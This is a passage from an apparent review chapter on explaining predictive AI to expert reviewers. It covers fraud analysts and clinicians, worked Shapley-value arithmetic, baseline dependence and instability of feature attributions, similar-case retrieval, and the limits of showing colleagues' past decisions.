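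Professions also differ on whether a past case is a legitimate reason for a decision. Fraud analysts wanted to know what their team usually does. Child-welfare screeners are discouraged from basing a decision about one family on its resemblance to another. Doctors are in between, since they learn from past patients but know that resemblances can mislead. The Toronto clinicians pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. A developer can ask reviewers whether they could cite a similar past case in the file as a reason for their decision.

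What experts need also depends on whom they have to convince. A fraud analyst rarely has to defend an approved order to anyone, but clinicians explain their decisions to patients, families and the next shift. The Bristol staff wanted help with handovers, because a doctor returning to the ward can struggle to work out what is wrong with a patient who has been there for weeks. They suggested organising the information by organ system, which is how some of them already think through a case.

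In court, the other side must be able to challenge the evidence. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 interviews with people working in or closely with medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One legal expert objected to using risk scores in place of expert testimony about whether a defendant will reoffend. A defence lawyer can cross-examine a witness about their reasoning and qualifications, but can't cross-examine a score. A feature attribution would show the lawyer how much each input contributed to the score, but there would still be no witness to question.

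Experts who advise others may need to see an AI's sources more than its reasons. The sustainability specialists in *SpheriCity* (2026) judged a chatbot's answers partly by whether visible citations let them trace the evidence. They preferred structured bullet points to long paragraphs because bullet points are easier to scan, compare and verify. They also wanted help working through trade-offs more than a single definitive answer.

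Finally, experts differ in how far they can trust the data. An analyst will usually accept a merchant's records of when a card first appeared in the shop. Clinicians trust the numbers less. A doctor in Bristol said that you have to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient, and a nurse pointed out that a blood pressure that is normal for most people is abnormal for some patients. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a participant who used AI to look for bleeding on scans wanted a warning when a scan was of poor quality or differed from the AI's training data. Several other participants wanted to know why the AI had not chosen a different answer.

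*From Tool to Agent* also found that workers in the same profession wanted different support depending on whether they were checking their own judgment, reasoning through an uncertain case or learning the job. A trainee may need detail that would only slow down an expert. Designers who interview only senior staff could therefore build a screen that doesn't suit trainees.

### Liking a display and deciding better with it

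The biggest weakness of all these methods is that people can want something that doesn't help them. The study of doctors treating injured children is useful here because the same project asked the doctors what they wanted and then tested it.

Mastrianni and colleagues first surveyed 19 physicians. Seventeen thought the software should recommend a treatment, and 15 thought it should show the patient information its model had used. Only three wanted details of how well the model performed. The researchers then built two displays. The first summarised the patient's condition, highlighting abnormal findings and changes over time. The second added the model's risk estimates and recommendations to the end of the same summary.

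Thirty-five clinicians from six hospital systems worked through 12 simulated emergencies under time pressure, deciding in each whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in three cases, the summary in three, and the summary with recommendations in six. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

Afterwards, the clinicians ranked both displays as more effective than no support, but the experiment found clear evidence of better decisions only for the display that included recommendations. With the summary alone, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times those without support, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.98, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. With recommendations as well, the odds were 1.80 times those without support, with an interval of 1.21 to 2.70. The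 experiment was too small to rule out a slight benefit from the summary alone, and it found no significant difference between the two displays.

Chance or the mix of cases may account for part of the improvement, so even the better result doesn't prove that the recommendations were responsible. The two displays looked the same until the end of a case, when one of them showed a recommendation. But among the answers that clinicians settled before then and never changed, 64% were correct with that display and 55% with the other.

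Still, someone who chose a display based on interviews with clinicians might well have chosen the wrong one. Some doctors in this study worried about having to defend a decision that went against the software, and 12 of the 35 clinicians said they ignored its recommendations. One of the Bristol doctors was "really uncomfortable" with a system recommending an action and wanted to see the data and decide alone. That request was close to the summary display, which had no clear benefit.

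Hou and Wang's survey has a related problem, because the written reasons that clinicians liked best came from GPT-4, a language model that had no part in the prediction. The researchers gave it the patient's note and the predicted outcome and asked for the three best reasons on each side. So the clinicians were praising a plausible argument for the prediction, which may not have been the predictive model's basis for it. The researchers had also checked the examples for obvious mistakes before the survey, so the clinicians didn't see what the method produces when it fails.

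Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict the model's output. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that success on this task is a poor guide to success in real ones, because the task leaves out what users need to know. They argue that the qualities of a good explanation depend on what the person is trying to do.

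In interviews, experts can say which facts they look up, which words they use, what their rules forbid and where they lose time, and an observer can check most of this by watching them work. They are much less reliable about whether a new display would improve their decisions. A developer should treat their preferences as ideas to test and also observe their behaviour, such as whether they open a panel they asked for and whether they do anything different afterwards.

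### Turning remarks into questions

Before designing anything, the developer can turn each of the experts' remarks into a question that can be answered for a particular case. "It should be more transparent" is too vague to build from, so the interviewer has to ask when the expert last needed transparency and what they would have done with it. If an expert asks for an "accurate" explanation, the interviewer has to find out whether they want it to describe the model faithfully or to be correct about the case.

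The table does this for remarks from several of the studies. The remarks are paraphrased.

| What the expert said | Study | Question the interface must answer |
|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about what the score means to use it. | Zytek and colleagues | What event does the score predict, and over what period? |
| The tool counts two parents' missing birth dates as protective, which can't be right. | Zytek and colleagues | Does this line describe the family or a gap in the records? |
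| What matters is the trend. | Clark and colleagues | How has this measurement changed since yesterday? |
| Tell me if my scan doesn't match the data you learned from. | *From Tool to Agent* | Is there anything about this case that makes the output less reliable? |
| I can't tell how correct the explanation is. | Lakkaraju and colleagues | How closely does the explanation match what the model did? |
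| Does this reason fit how my team decides? | Amarasinghe and colleagues | What did colleagues decide on recent orders like this one? |

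## Working out which questions an attribution can answer

A feature attribution can help with experts' questions about the model. Most of their questions, however, are about the customer, the records or the team's past decisions, which are not part of the attribution calculation.

### Calculating an attribution by hand

Imagine a fraud model with only two features: whether the delivery address differs from the billing address, and whether the card is new to the shop. One purchase has both a mismatched address and a new card, and the model scores it 590. To divide up the credit for that score, a SHAP program works out what score to expect when it knows only some of these facts:

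| What the program knows | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 500 |
| Address mismatch only | 530 |
| New card only | 520 |
| Both | 590 |

The 500 is the average score of a set of reference cases, in this example all of the merchant's purchases. To get the 530, the program gives every reference case an address mismatch, leaves the card as it was, and averages the resulting scores. It gets the 520 in the same way, using the new card.

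The program can reveal the two features in either order. If the mismatch comes first, it raises the expected score by 30, and the new card then adds 60. If the card comes first, it adds 20, and the mismatch then adds 70. Averaging the two orders gives the mismatch 50 points and the new card 40. These add up to the 90 points between 500 and 590.

For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

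φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score given only the values of the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when i is added to S. The real fraud model has 111 features, which makes more than 10³³ sets for each feature, so programs use shortcuts or samples.

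### Compared with what?

The system approves most purchases automatically, so the analyst might more naturally compare this purchase with others in the review band. Suppose that, with those as the reference cases, the expected score is 560 with neither feature known, 570 with the mismatch, 575 with the new card and 590 with both.

The mismatch now adds 10 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 12.5. The new card adds 15 or 20, for an average of 17.5. The new card now tops the list, although the purchase, the model and the score have not changed. This can happen if mismatched addresses are more common than new cards among purchases under review, since a feature that most of the reference cases share does little to distinguish this purchase from them.

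Both lists are correct. The first explains why this purchase scores 90 points more than the average purchase, and the second why it scores 30 points more than the average purchase under review. Every attribution depends on a comparison like this, but the screen rarely shows which one, so an analyst who reads "raised the score" usually can't tell what it was raised from.

The same thing happens with more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a loan applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The missed payments contributed most to the applicant's worse score when the comparison group was a broad sample of applicants who had just passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the applicant was compared with passing applicants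 who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this dependence on the baseline is a fault only if someone fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct attribution. That seems right, but by that standard most of the lists reviewers see are at fault.

### Several definitions of a Shapley value

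Developers also have to decide how the program fills in the features it treats as unknown. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows the effect of this choice with an imaginary model that recommends people for jobs with a moving company. The model recommends every man and no women, and it ignores whether an applicant is good at lifting. In the example's data, 90% of applicants are men, and everyone who lifts well is a man.

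The model's output is 1 for a man who lifts well and 0.9 on average. One version of the Shapley value fills in missing features using applicants who match on the known ones. Since all the good lifters are men, knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation, so this version gives sex and lifting 0.05 each. A second version fills in missing features using all applicants, and gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. A third treats every combination of features as equally likely, and gives sex 0.50 and lifting 0.

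Developers often justify Shapley values on the grounds that no other method satisfies a certain set of reasonable rules. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that there are so many ways to apply the method, with such different results, that this uniqueness is meaningless. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions, counting two kinds of fixed baseline separately:

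| Version | Where the missing values come from |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One chosen set of values, such as all zeros or all averages |
| Uniform | Anywhere in the allowed range, with every value equally likely |
| Marginal | Whole reference cases, regardless of the known features |
| Joint-marginal | Reference cases, with each feature drawn separately |
| Conditional | Reference cases that resemble this one on the known features |
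| Counterfactual | An altered version of the case that would get a different result |
| Filtered conditional | Reference cases whose scores fall within a chosen range |

The review-band baseline in the example belongs in the last row. In the tests by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, this version concentrated the credit on the fewest features, but its attributions were the most sensitive to small changes in the input, and reviewers tended to find them confusing. The researchers note that data of this kind rarely has a neutral reference point, so no baseline is a safe default.

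### Putting the experts' questions to the example

If the customer mistyped the billing address, the mismatch still gets 50 points, because the formula uses only the model, the recorded features and the reference cases.

If one reference case in ten has a mismatch, correcting the address would lower the score by about 78 points, not 50. The expected score of 520 for a new card is then an average in which the tenth of cases with a mismatch score 590 and the other nine-tenths score about 512. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that misread attributions this way, treating an attribution as the amount the prediction would change if the feature changed.

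Next, suppose the team has approved 98 of the last 100 purchases with mismatched addresses because they were gifts. The mismatch still gets 50 points because the formula doesn't include the team's decisions. If the merchant retrained the model on the outcomes of those purchases, the model might give mismatches less weight, and the 50 might shrink. But the analyst would see only the smaller number and couldn't tell from it that the team's experience was the reason.

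The attribution also can't include evidence the model never received. Perhaps the buyer phoned the shop to say the camera was a present for a sister, and the note is in a customer-service system the model doesn't use. Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, so the program divides all 90 points between the address and the card, with no sign that a relevant fact is missing.

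The formula includes no outcomes either, so it can't show how accurate an explanation has been on earlier cases.

### How LIME and TreeInterpreter differ

TreeInterpreter uses only one order of the features, the order in which the tree checks them. If a tree with the same expected scores checked the address first, TreeInterpreter would give the mismatch 30 points and the card 60. If the tree checked the card first, the mismatch would get 70 and the card 20, so the top reason depends on which feature the tree checks first.

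LIME's weights estimate how steeply the score changes with each feature, so they need not add up to 90. LIME also uses a weighted sum, which has only one weight for each feature. In the example, the new card matters more when there is a mismatch, so its weight is a compromise between the cases with and without a mismatch.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured how well this approximation fit a random forest that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. LIME's weighted sum typically accounted for about 55% of the variation in the model's output near a case, but in a fifth of the explanations it accounted for less than half. A reviewer who sees only the top few weights can't tell when the fit is poor.

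In the 2021 fraud study, LIME's lists drew on only 34 of the 111 features, while SHAP's drew on 89 and TreeInterpreter's on 107. TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3% of its lists, about half as often as LIME's did. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the analysts liked LIME least because its lists kept repeating the same features.

LIME may have listed only 34 of the 111 features because a few features affect the score of nearly every purchase and its approximation keeps selecting them. All three programs explained the same model, so LIME's shorter list doesn't show that the model ignored the other 77. A feature that appears in nine explanations out of ten can be correctly reported and still give the analyst little help in telling one purchase from another. Listing more features doesn't prove that a program's explanations are better, since a program that picked features at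 random would eventually list all 111.

### When the list changes by itself

Even a single program can give different reasons for the same score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and case in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. The versions they studied save time by sampling, using 100 reference cases in the main tests, and a new sample can change the result. In their opening example, a model rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while another lists savings, checking account status and credit history.

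How often the top feature changes between runs depends on the data. For a neural network trained on data from 45,000 borrowers, two runs put different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. Summarising the reference cases into a few typical ones made the lists more consistent between runs, but also moved them away from the results for the full set, because the summary is a different baseline.

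Patel's results are more reassuring for reviewers who read only the top of the list. When SHAP or LIME ran again on the same cases, the top three features typically stayed the same, though LIME's full ranking varied more than SHAP's. Patel also tried six ways of rounding people's ages into broad groups before the model received them. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the top three features again typically stayed the same. However, the points SHAP gave to age often changed by much more than they did between repeated runs, so a reviewer who compares the sizes of the bars could be misled.

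TreeSHAP, the version in the fraud studies, calculates its values directly from the trees, so it gives the same list each time for a fixed model and baseline. But merchants retrain their models, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no method can fully protect a ranking from retraining when features are closely related. They consider three properties:

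- A faithful ranking matches the importance that the model actually gives each feature.
- A stable ranking survives retraining.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, such as an address mismatch and the distance between the two addresses. Training can produce one model that relies mainly on the mismatch and another, equally good, that relies mainly on the distance. A ranking of the two features must therefore change between the models, be wrong about one of them, or call the features tied.

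Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models made reversals rare but meant reporting some features as tied. The proof covers a feature's overall importance in a model, not its rank in a single case, but analysts could face the same problem. After a model update, the top reason listed for a familiar kind of purchase might change even though nothing about fraud had changed.

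Switching methods doesn't avoid the problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### What attributions do well

Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to describe a model's output, and some jobs need exactly that. An engineer wants the address mismatch to keep its 50 points even when it turns out to be a typing error, because the model did respond to it. If the shop's address form causes many such errors, the attributions can help the engineer see how much those errors affect the scores.

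Reviewers can sometimes find faults this way too. The Colorado child-welfare screeners saw in the list that the model counted parents' missing birth dates as protective, and they recognised from their own knowledge of families that this was a mistake.

This use is also easier to test than helping people make decisions. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers plant a telltale word in a text classifier's training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether an attribution ranks the word near the top. This test has a known right answer, whereas there is no reference answer for the reasons behind a borderline fraud score.

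Attribution can also help auditors if they choose the definition carefully. In the moving-company example, two of the three versions show that the model relies only on sex, while the other makes lifting look equally important. Caraker and colleagues add that an audit for features that stand in for race or sex can reach a different conclusion after retraining if those features are closely related to others. An auditor should therefore state the baseline and check several retrained models before drawing a conclusion.

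### Whether a better baseline would help

A merchant could choose a comparison that analysts care about, such as purchases the team approved in the past. Lenders already do something similar. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a method that compares a declined applicant with a reference point the model would approve and divides the difference between their predictions among the features. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official guidance on Regulation B, a US credit rule, describes comparisons both with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants.

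Suppose the merchant's reference cases are past purchases that the team approved as gifts. All of them have mismatched addresses, and new cards are as common among them as among the merchant's other purchases. Because every reference case has a mismatch, the expected score starts at 530 and the mismatch gets 0 points. The new card gets 60. This list is more useful to the analyst because it removes a reason that doesn't distinguish the purchase from ones the team approved.

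However, the approvals themselves didn't produce the zero, because the program uses only the features of the reference cases. If the merchant replaced those cases with purchases that had the same addresses and cards but that the team had declined as fraud, the values would still be 0 and 60. The analyst would learn about the team's decisions only from a label such as "compared with approved gifts", and even then wouldn't know how many similar purchases the team had declined. Once the merchant has found the relevant past cases, it could simply show the analyst how the team decided them.

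Reference cases that closely resemble the present purchase can also hide a problem, because they leave fewer differences for the attribution to explain. If a fraudulent purchase had exactly the same features as its reference cases, every feature would get an attribution of zero.

Sudjianto and Burakov study another quantity that comes closer to showing whether a reason points to actual fraud. Their "conditional weight of evidence" measures how much one characteristic changes the odds of an outcome once everything else in the record is known. Suppose 10% of purchases that share all of this one's other characteristics are fraudulent, but 20% of those that also have the mismatch are. The mismatch then raises the odds of fraud from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4, a factor of 2.25. The weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 0.81.

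This number describes fraud rather than the model's score, but in practice someone has to estimate it, often from the model's own predictions. In simulations of loan default, the estimates were less reliable for weak effects. If an important warning sign appears in the record twice, each copy gets a weight of zero because the other already provides the information. Like a Shapley value, the number is calculated from the record as entered, so it wouldn't reveal the typing error.

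The table below applies to an attribution for a single case, shown without any other information.

| Question | Does the attribution answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which features moved this score away from the baseline? | Answered | Shapley values are defined this way, though LIME only approximates the model and sampling can change the list. |
| Why does this case score higher than others in my queue? | Partly answered | The baseline has to consist of those cases, and the screen has to state this. |
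| Is the model relying on something it shouldn't? | Partly answered | An expert may recognise a bad reason, but some versions credit features that the model ignores. |
| Does this line describe the customer or a gap in the records? | Partly answered | The line may show that a value is missing, but not why. |
| How closely does the explanation match what the model did? | Partly answered | Shapley values add up to the score difference by design. LIME's fit is measurable, but the list doesn't include it. |
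| What would the score be if this fact were corrected? | Not answered | Someone has to correct the record and run the model again. |
| Is the stated fact true? | Not answered | The calculation takes every recorded value as given. |
| What did colleagues decide in cases like this? | Not answered | The formula contains no decisions. |
| How often has this reason pointed to real fraud? | Not answered | The formula contains no outcomes. |
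| Is there relevant evidence that the model didn't have? | Not answered | All of the credit goes to features that the model received. |
| Is the score less reliable than usual for this case? | Not answered | The program divides up a wrong score in the same way as a right one. |

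## Showing how past cases were decided

The merchant's records might show the fraud analysts what their colleagues decided and how often a reason has indicated real fraud. A feature attribution can't show either. The analysts are asking for three comparisons, which need different data and can support opposite conclusions.

| Comparison | Question about the camera purchase | Records needed | Calculation |
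|---|---|---|---|
| Team practice | Do analysts here treat a new card as a reason to decline? | The reasons analysts gave for past decisions | How often they cited the card when declining a purchase made with a new one |
| Precedent | What did analysts decide on purchases like this one? | The features of past purchases and the decisions on them | The share of the most similar purchases that they approved |
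| Track record | When the model has given this reason before, how often was there fraud? | The explanation shown at the time and the eventual outcome | The fraud rate among purchases with this reason at the top of the list |

Suppose analysts rarely cite a new card as a reason to decline and approve most purchases made with one. If 25% of the purchases with a new card at the top of the list turn out to be fraudulent, compared with 15% in the review band as a whole, the team should give a new card more weight. A screen that merged the three comparisons into one figure, such as "87% consistent with past decisions", would hide this.

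### Team practice

A log of decisions records what analysts chose but not why. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked their analysts after each order which pieces of data they had used. A merchant could ask the same question during live reviews, although this would make every review longer. Without the answers, the merchant can only compare how often analysts decline purchases made with a new card and purchases made without one. If new cards tend to be used for expensive purchases, any difference may be due to the price rather than the card.

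Experts can also write down in advance which reasons they consider sound. For *T-FIX* (2025), researchers worked with five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists to draw up criteria for judging written explanations in seven domains. A program can score explanations by how well they match the criteria. The experts left about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged, so the drafts may have shaped what they accepted. Teams that disagree can add or remove criteria, which would suit fraud analysts who don't all decide cases the same way.

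A quick way to check an explanation is to ask reviewers whether they would give the same reason to a colleague. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) asked medical experts this question. The experts found arguments based on feature attribution more plausible than the two other kinds they saw, but most said they were unlikely to explain a case to a colleague that way.

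### The track record of a reason

To build a track record, the merchant has to save the list each analyst saw, because a retrained model might produce a different list for the same purchase. The merchant also has to decide what counts as "right". In the review band, the model gives a middling score instead of a verdict, so the merchant can only count how many purchases with a given reason turned out to be fraudulent.

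That count should be compared across purchases with similar scores, because purchases with a new card at the top of the list may have higher scores, which the analyst can already see. Suppose that among purchases scoring between 540 and 580, 24% of those with a new card at the top were fraudulent, compared with 14% of the rest. The analyst would then learn something from the reason beyond the score, which would not be the case if both figures were 17%.

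If a reason appears on almost every list, as LIME's most common one did in the 2021 fraud study, its track record can't be informative, because the fraud rate among purchases with that reason would be close to the rate for all purchases.

A merchant could also track how accurate the model has been on each type of purchase. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes a "self-assessing" AI that uses a 517-node decision tree to show users where it is strong or weak. Such a record could warn an analyst about a group of purchases that the model often misjudges, whatever explanation comes with its predictions.

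### Finding similar purchases

To see precedents, the merchant needs similar-case retrieval, which finds past cases like the present one and shows how they were decided or turned out. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a version tried with fraud analysts at a Dutch bank.

The developer first chooses which features count towards similarity and puts them on a common scale. Without scaling, a $100 difference in price would outweigh a 90-day difference in card age. Duplicate features also distort the comparison, because an address described by ten features counts ten times as much as a card described by one.

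The program then measures the distance between the present purchase and each past one:

distance = √[ sum over all features of weight × (present value − past value)² ]

Besides weighting all features equally, Weerts and colleagues tried weighting each feature by its average absolute SHAP value across all cases, and by its SHAP value for the present case. In a fourth version, they replaced the feature values with SHAP values, so that two cases were close if their features had contributed similarly to the model's scores.

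Next, the program picks the nearest cases. To find out how many it should show, Weerts and colleagues simulated an analyst whose suspicion equals the share of those cases that were fraudulent, with closer cases counting more. If three cases lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 and only the closest was fraudulent, the weights are 1, ½ and ¼, and the suspicion is 1 ÷ 1.75, or 57%. Without the weighting, it would be 33%.

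On the bank's fraud data and two of three public datasets, this simulated analyst usually ranked the model's alerts better than the model's own score did. On the fraud data, it typically needed at least 20 past cases to do so, far more than anyone could read one by one in a minute. Ignoring distance gave the worst results on every dataset, and distances based on SHAP values usually gave the best.

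Finally, the screen has to make that many cases readable. Weerts and colleagues drew each case as a dot, placed similar cases close together, and coloured the dots to show which cases were fraudulent and which were genuine. The dots showed only these outcomes, so a merchant that wants to show precedents would have to add the analysts' decisions. The four analysts who tried the tool rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average, but Weerts and colleagues did not measure whether it improved the analysts' decisions.

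### Why the program and the analyst may pick different cases

Suppose the model treats a card as new only during its first week. The table compares the camera purchase with three past purchases on two features, where a difference of 30 days or $1,000 is one unit of distance.

| Purchase | Card first seen | Price | Distance in features | Attributions (card, price) | Distance in attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
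| Camera | 2 days ago | $900 | | +40, +10 | |
| A | 9 days ago | $900 | 0.23 | −5, +10 | 45.0 |
| B | 1 day ago | $300 | 0.60 | +40, +5 | 5.0 |
| C | 20 days ago | $1,200 | 0.67 | −5, +15 | 45.3 |

Purchase A has the closest features to the purchase under review, but its card had just passed the one-week mark, so the model scored it for different reasons. Purchase B has the closest attributions, although it cost a third as much. An analyst might choose C, because its buyer had also just replaced an expired card and was sending a present. Neither distance can reflect these circumstances, because the model has no features for them.

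Each way of choosing similar cases suits a different purpose. Past purchases with similar attributions help an analyst judge whether the model tends to be right when it weighs features this way, although which purchases count as similar depends on the baseline used to compute the attributions. An analyst looking for a precedent needs purchases that colleagues would agree are alike.

A program can learn what people consider alike. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, collected judgments about which of two images looked more like a third. They trained a classifier both to match these judgments and to classify the images correctly. Lay people then classified chest X-rays for pneumonia with the help of the nearest example from each class. These lay people were right 79.1% of the time, 15.3% more than with examples chosen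 by an ordinary classifier.

In a second task, telling butterflies from moths, the new examples improved accuracy by 34.8% over the ordinary classifier's examples and by 17.8% over random ones. So people did worse with the ordinary classifier's "similar" examples than with random examples. A merchant that picks similar cases using whatever distance its model provides could have the same problem.

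### Examples that persuade and examples that inform

The choice of examples can also push a reviewer towards the model's answer. Liu and colleagues warn against showing the closest example from the predicted class beside a distant one from the other class, because this makes the prediction look right whether or not it is. The similar-patient display in Hou and Wang's survey had a milder form of this problem, because it retrieved only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. A clinician would have seen three supporting cases even when the model was wrong.

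Showing the nearest cases with each outcome avoids this. For the camera purchase, the system could show the closest purchases that proved genuine and the closest that proved fraudulent, and note how common each kind is. Without the note, seeing equal numbers of each could make fraud look much more likely than it is.

Typical examples can be more useful than the closest ones for spotting a model's mistakes. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people who didn't know the Kannada script to judge a model's readings of handwritten digits. One group saw the three nearest examples of the predicted digit, and the other saw three examples chosen to be typical of it. On a five-point scale of correctness, the second group rated the model's wrong readings 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the first group. The two groups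 rated correct readings almost the same. Typical examples probably made it easier to see that a misread digit didn't match the prediction.

Both experiments tested lay people. Experts already know what a typical case looks like, so they may gain less from examples, or they may be better at noticing when an example doesn't apply. The results still show that a program's choice of examples can matter as much as whether it shows any.

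### Declined purchases have no outcome

Suppose the program finds 40 past purchases similar to the camera purchase. Analysts approved 34 of them, and 2 of those proved fraudulent. They declined the other 6, and nobody knows whether those were fraudulent, because a payment that never went through can't be disputed.

The fraud rate among the approved purchases, 2 in 34 or 5.9%, is too low for the group as a whole if the analysts have any skill. They approved those purchases because they looked safe, so fraud would have been more common among the six they declined, and the more skilled the analysts are, the further 5.9% falls below the rate for the whole group.

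| If this many of the 6 declined purchases were fraudulent | Fraud rate for all 40 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 32 of 40 |
| Three | 12.5% | 35 of 40 |
| All six | 20% | 38 of 40 |

Counting every declined purchase as fraud would be just as misleading, because every refusal would then look correct. A team could never tell from its own records that it was turning away good customers.

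Chance adds further uncertainty. Even for purchases like the 34 approved ones, the true fraud rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 20%. Some recently approved purchases may also look genuine only because the cardholder hasn't noticed the charge yet.

The figures can still help the analyst decide. With the cost weights from the 2022 experiment, declining a purchase costs less than approving it only when the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%. Even if all six declined purchases were fraudulent, the fraud rate across the 40 would be 20%, so approving an average one would cost slightly less. But that average may not apply to the camera purchase, which may resemble the six declined purchases more than the 34 approved ones. The analyst can judge this only if the screen shows the two groups separately, for example as "34 approved, of which 2 proved fraudulent and 32 have no dispute so far; 6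 declined, true status unknown."

The merchant can recover some of the missing outcomes by having senior analysts contact the customers from a random sample of declined purchases, as they already do for some escalated ones. Sales records alone may not be enough, since Amarasinghe and colleagues could not tell from the merchant's data how often a wrongly declined customer completed the purchase another way.

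A merchant could also approve a small random share of the purchases that its analysts want to decline. This would give an unbiased estimate, but the merchant would pay for every fraud it let through. If it limited the test to cheap purchases, it would learn little about $900 cameras.

### Why child-welfare screeners rejected the idea

Missing outcomes are a more serious problem in child welfare. Zytek and colleagues' Colorado tool originally had a screen that showed the history of the current case alongside those of similar past cases, marking each referral, investigation and removal from home. The researchers removed the screen after screeners warned that relying on similar families can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies.

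A self-fulfilling prophecy could develop because an agency investigates only some families. In 2018, US agencies investigated 56% of the 4.3 million referrals they received and recorded the rest without an investigation. They found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated. Suppose a county has tended to investigate poor families more readily than rich ones. Its records will then contain more findings and removals for poor families, even if abuse is equally common in both groups. The similar-cases screen would make the next poor family look riskier, the screeners might order another investigation, and its result would join the record. Rich families would continue to look safe because the county had investigated them less often.

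The risk model learns from much the same records, so removing the screen doesn't remove the bias. But the screen could make the bias worse, because screeners might take the past cases as independent confirmation of the score.

The mock-up also defined similarity crudely, giving equal weight to each of the model's 461 factors. A family's resemblance to others could therefore depend more on how many factors described its past than on the current danger to the child. Better weights would fix that problem, but the investigations would still be missing.

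County officials suggested using the screen to investigate unusual predictions, outside live decisions. That seems a sensible compromise, because someone reviewing the model has time to ask why similar families had different histories, and no family's case depends on the answer that day.

### The case for precedent

The objection is weaker in fraud review, where the outcome of every approval eventually tests the team's judgment. Precedents could also make decisions more consistent. Two customers who place nearly identical orders should get the same answer, but the analysts in the 2021 experiment sometimes disagreed even about the same order. With a visible precedent, a manager could also ask an analyst why they departed from it.

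Reviewers can learn from their colleagues' cases, too. Some of the clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed wanted to see similar patients mainly to find out what other doctors had done and how it had worked. Herrmann (2026) draws a similar lesson in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* from companies that use AI to predict when machines need maintenance. Specialists there interpret the output together and use what they learn to change how they work and improve the system's rules.

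The best-known design of this kind is social transparency, which shows people how their colleagues responded to earlier AI advice. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Expanding Explainability* through four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants agreed that they wanted to know who did what with the AI's advice, when, and why.

The researchers then interviewed 29 people. Eight were salespeople, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or health care. Each participant imagined setting a price for a software sale. They first saw the AI's recommendation of $100 with a list of the features behind it, then named a price and said how confident they were in it. Next, they saw how many colleagues had followed the AI's advice, along with three colleagues' decisions, results and comments, and could change their answer.

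Twenty-six of the 29 participants lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Of the four kinds of information, participants ranked what happened and why well ahead of who and when.

These results show that colleagues' decisions can strongly influence people, but not that the new prices were better. The sale was imaginary, so there was no correct price, and nobody set a second price without seeing the comments. The researchers also wrote the comments, one of which described a director selling at a loss during the pandemic. If this invented director had raised prices instead, most participants would probably have raised theirs. The rise in confidence is also weak evidence, as it was in the fraud experiment.

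Some participants worried about groupthink, deference to senior people, and managers using records of past decisions for surveillance. One security analyst liked knowing that a colleague had made the same choice, because "It distributes the risk." This reassurance might help a nervous newcomer who escalates everything, but it could also make a team comfortable with a shared mistake.

Somebody also has to write the comments. A participant who had worked with cancer doctors said it was hard to get them to give a system feedback because they had so little time. Fraud analysts with a minute per purchase would probably be no more willing. The merchant could automatically record who made each decision, what they decided and when, and ask for a reason only when an analyst goes against the usual decision.

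Later work has mostly extended the idea. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that it suits large language models, because a company can record how people used a model's answers without understanding how the model works. *Social Explainability of AI* set out to test how non-technical explanations affect the trust of everyday users, who lack the expert knowledge to weigh against a colleague's opinion.

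### When practice has changed or past decisions were poor

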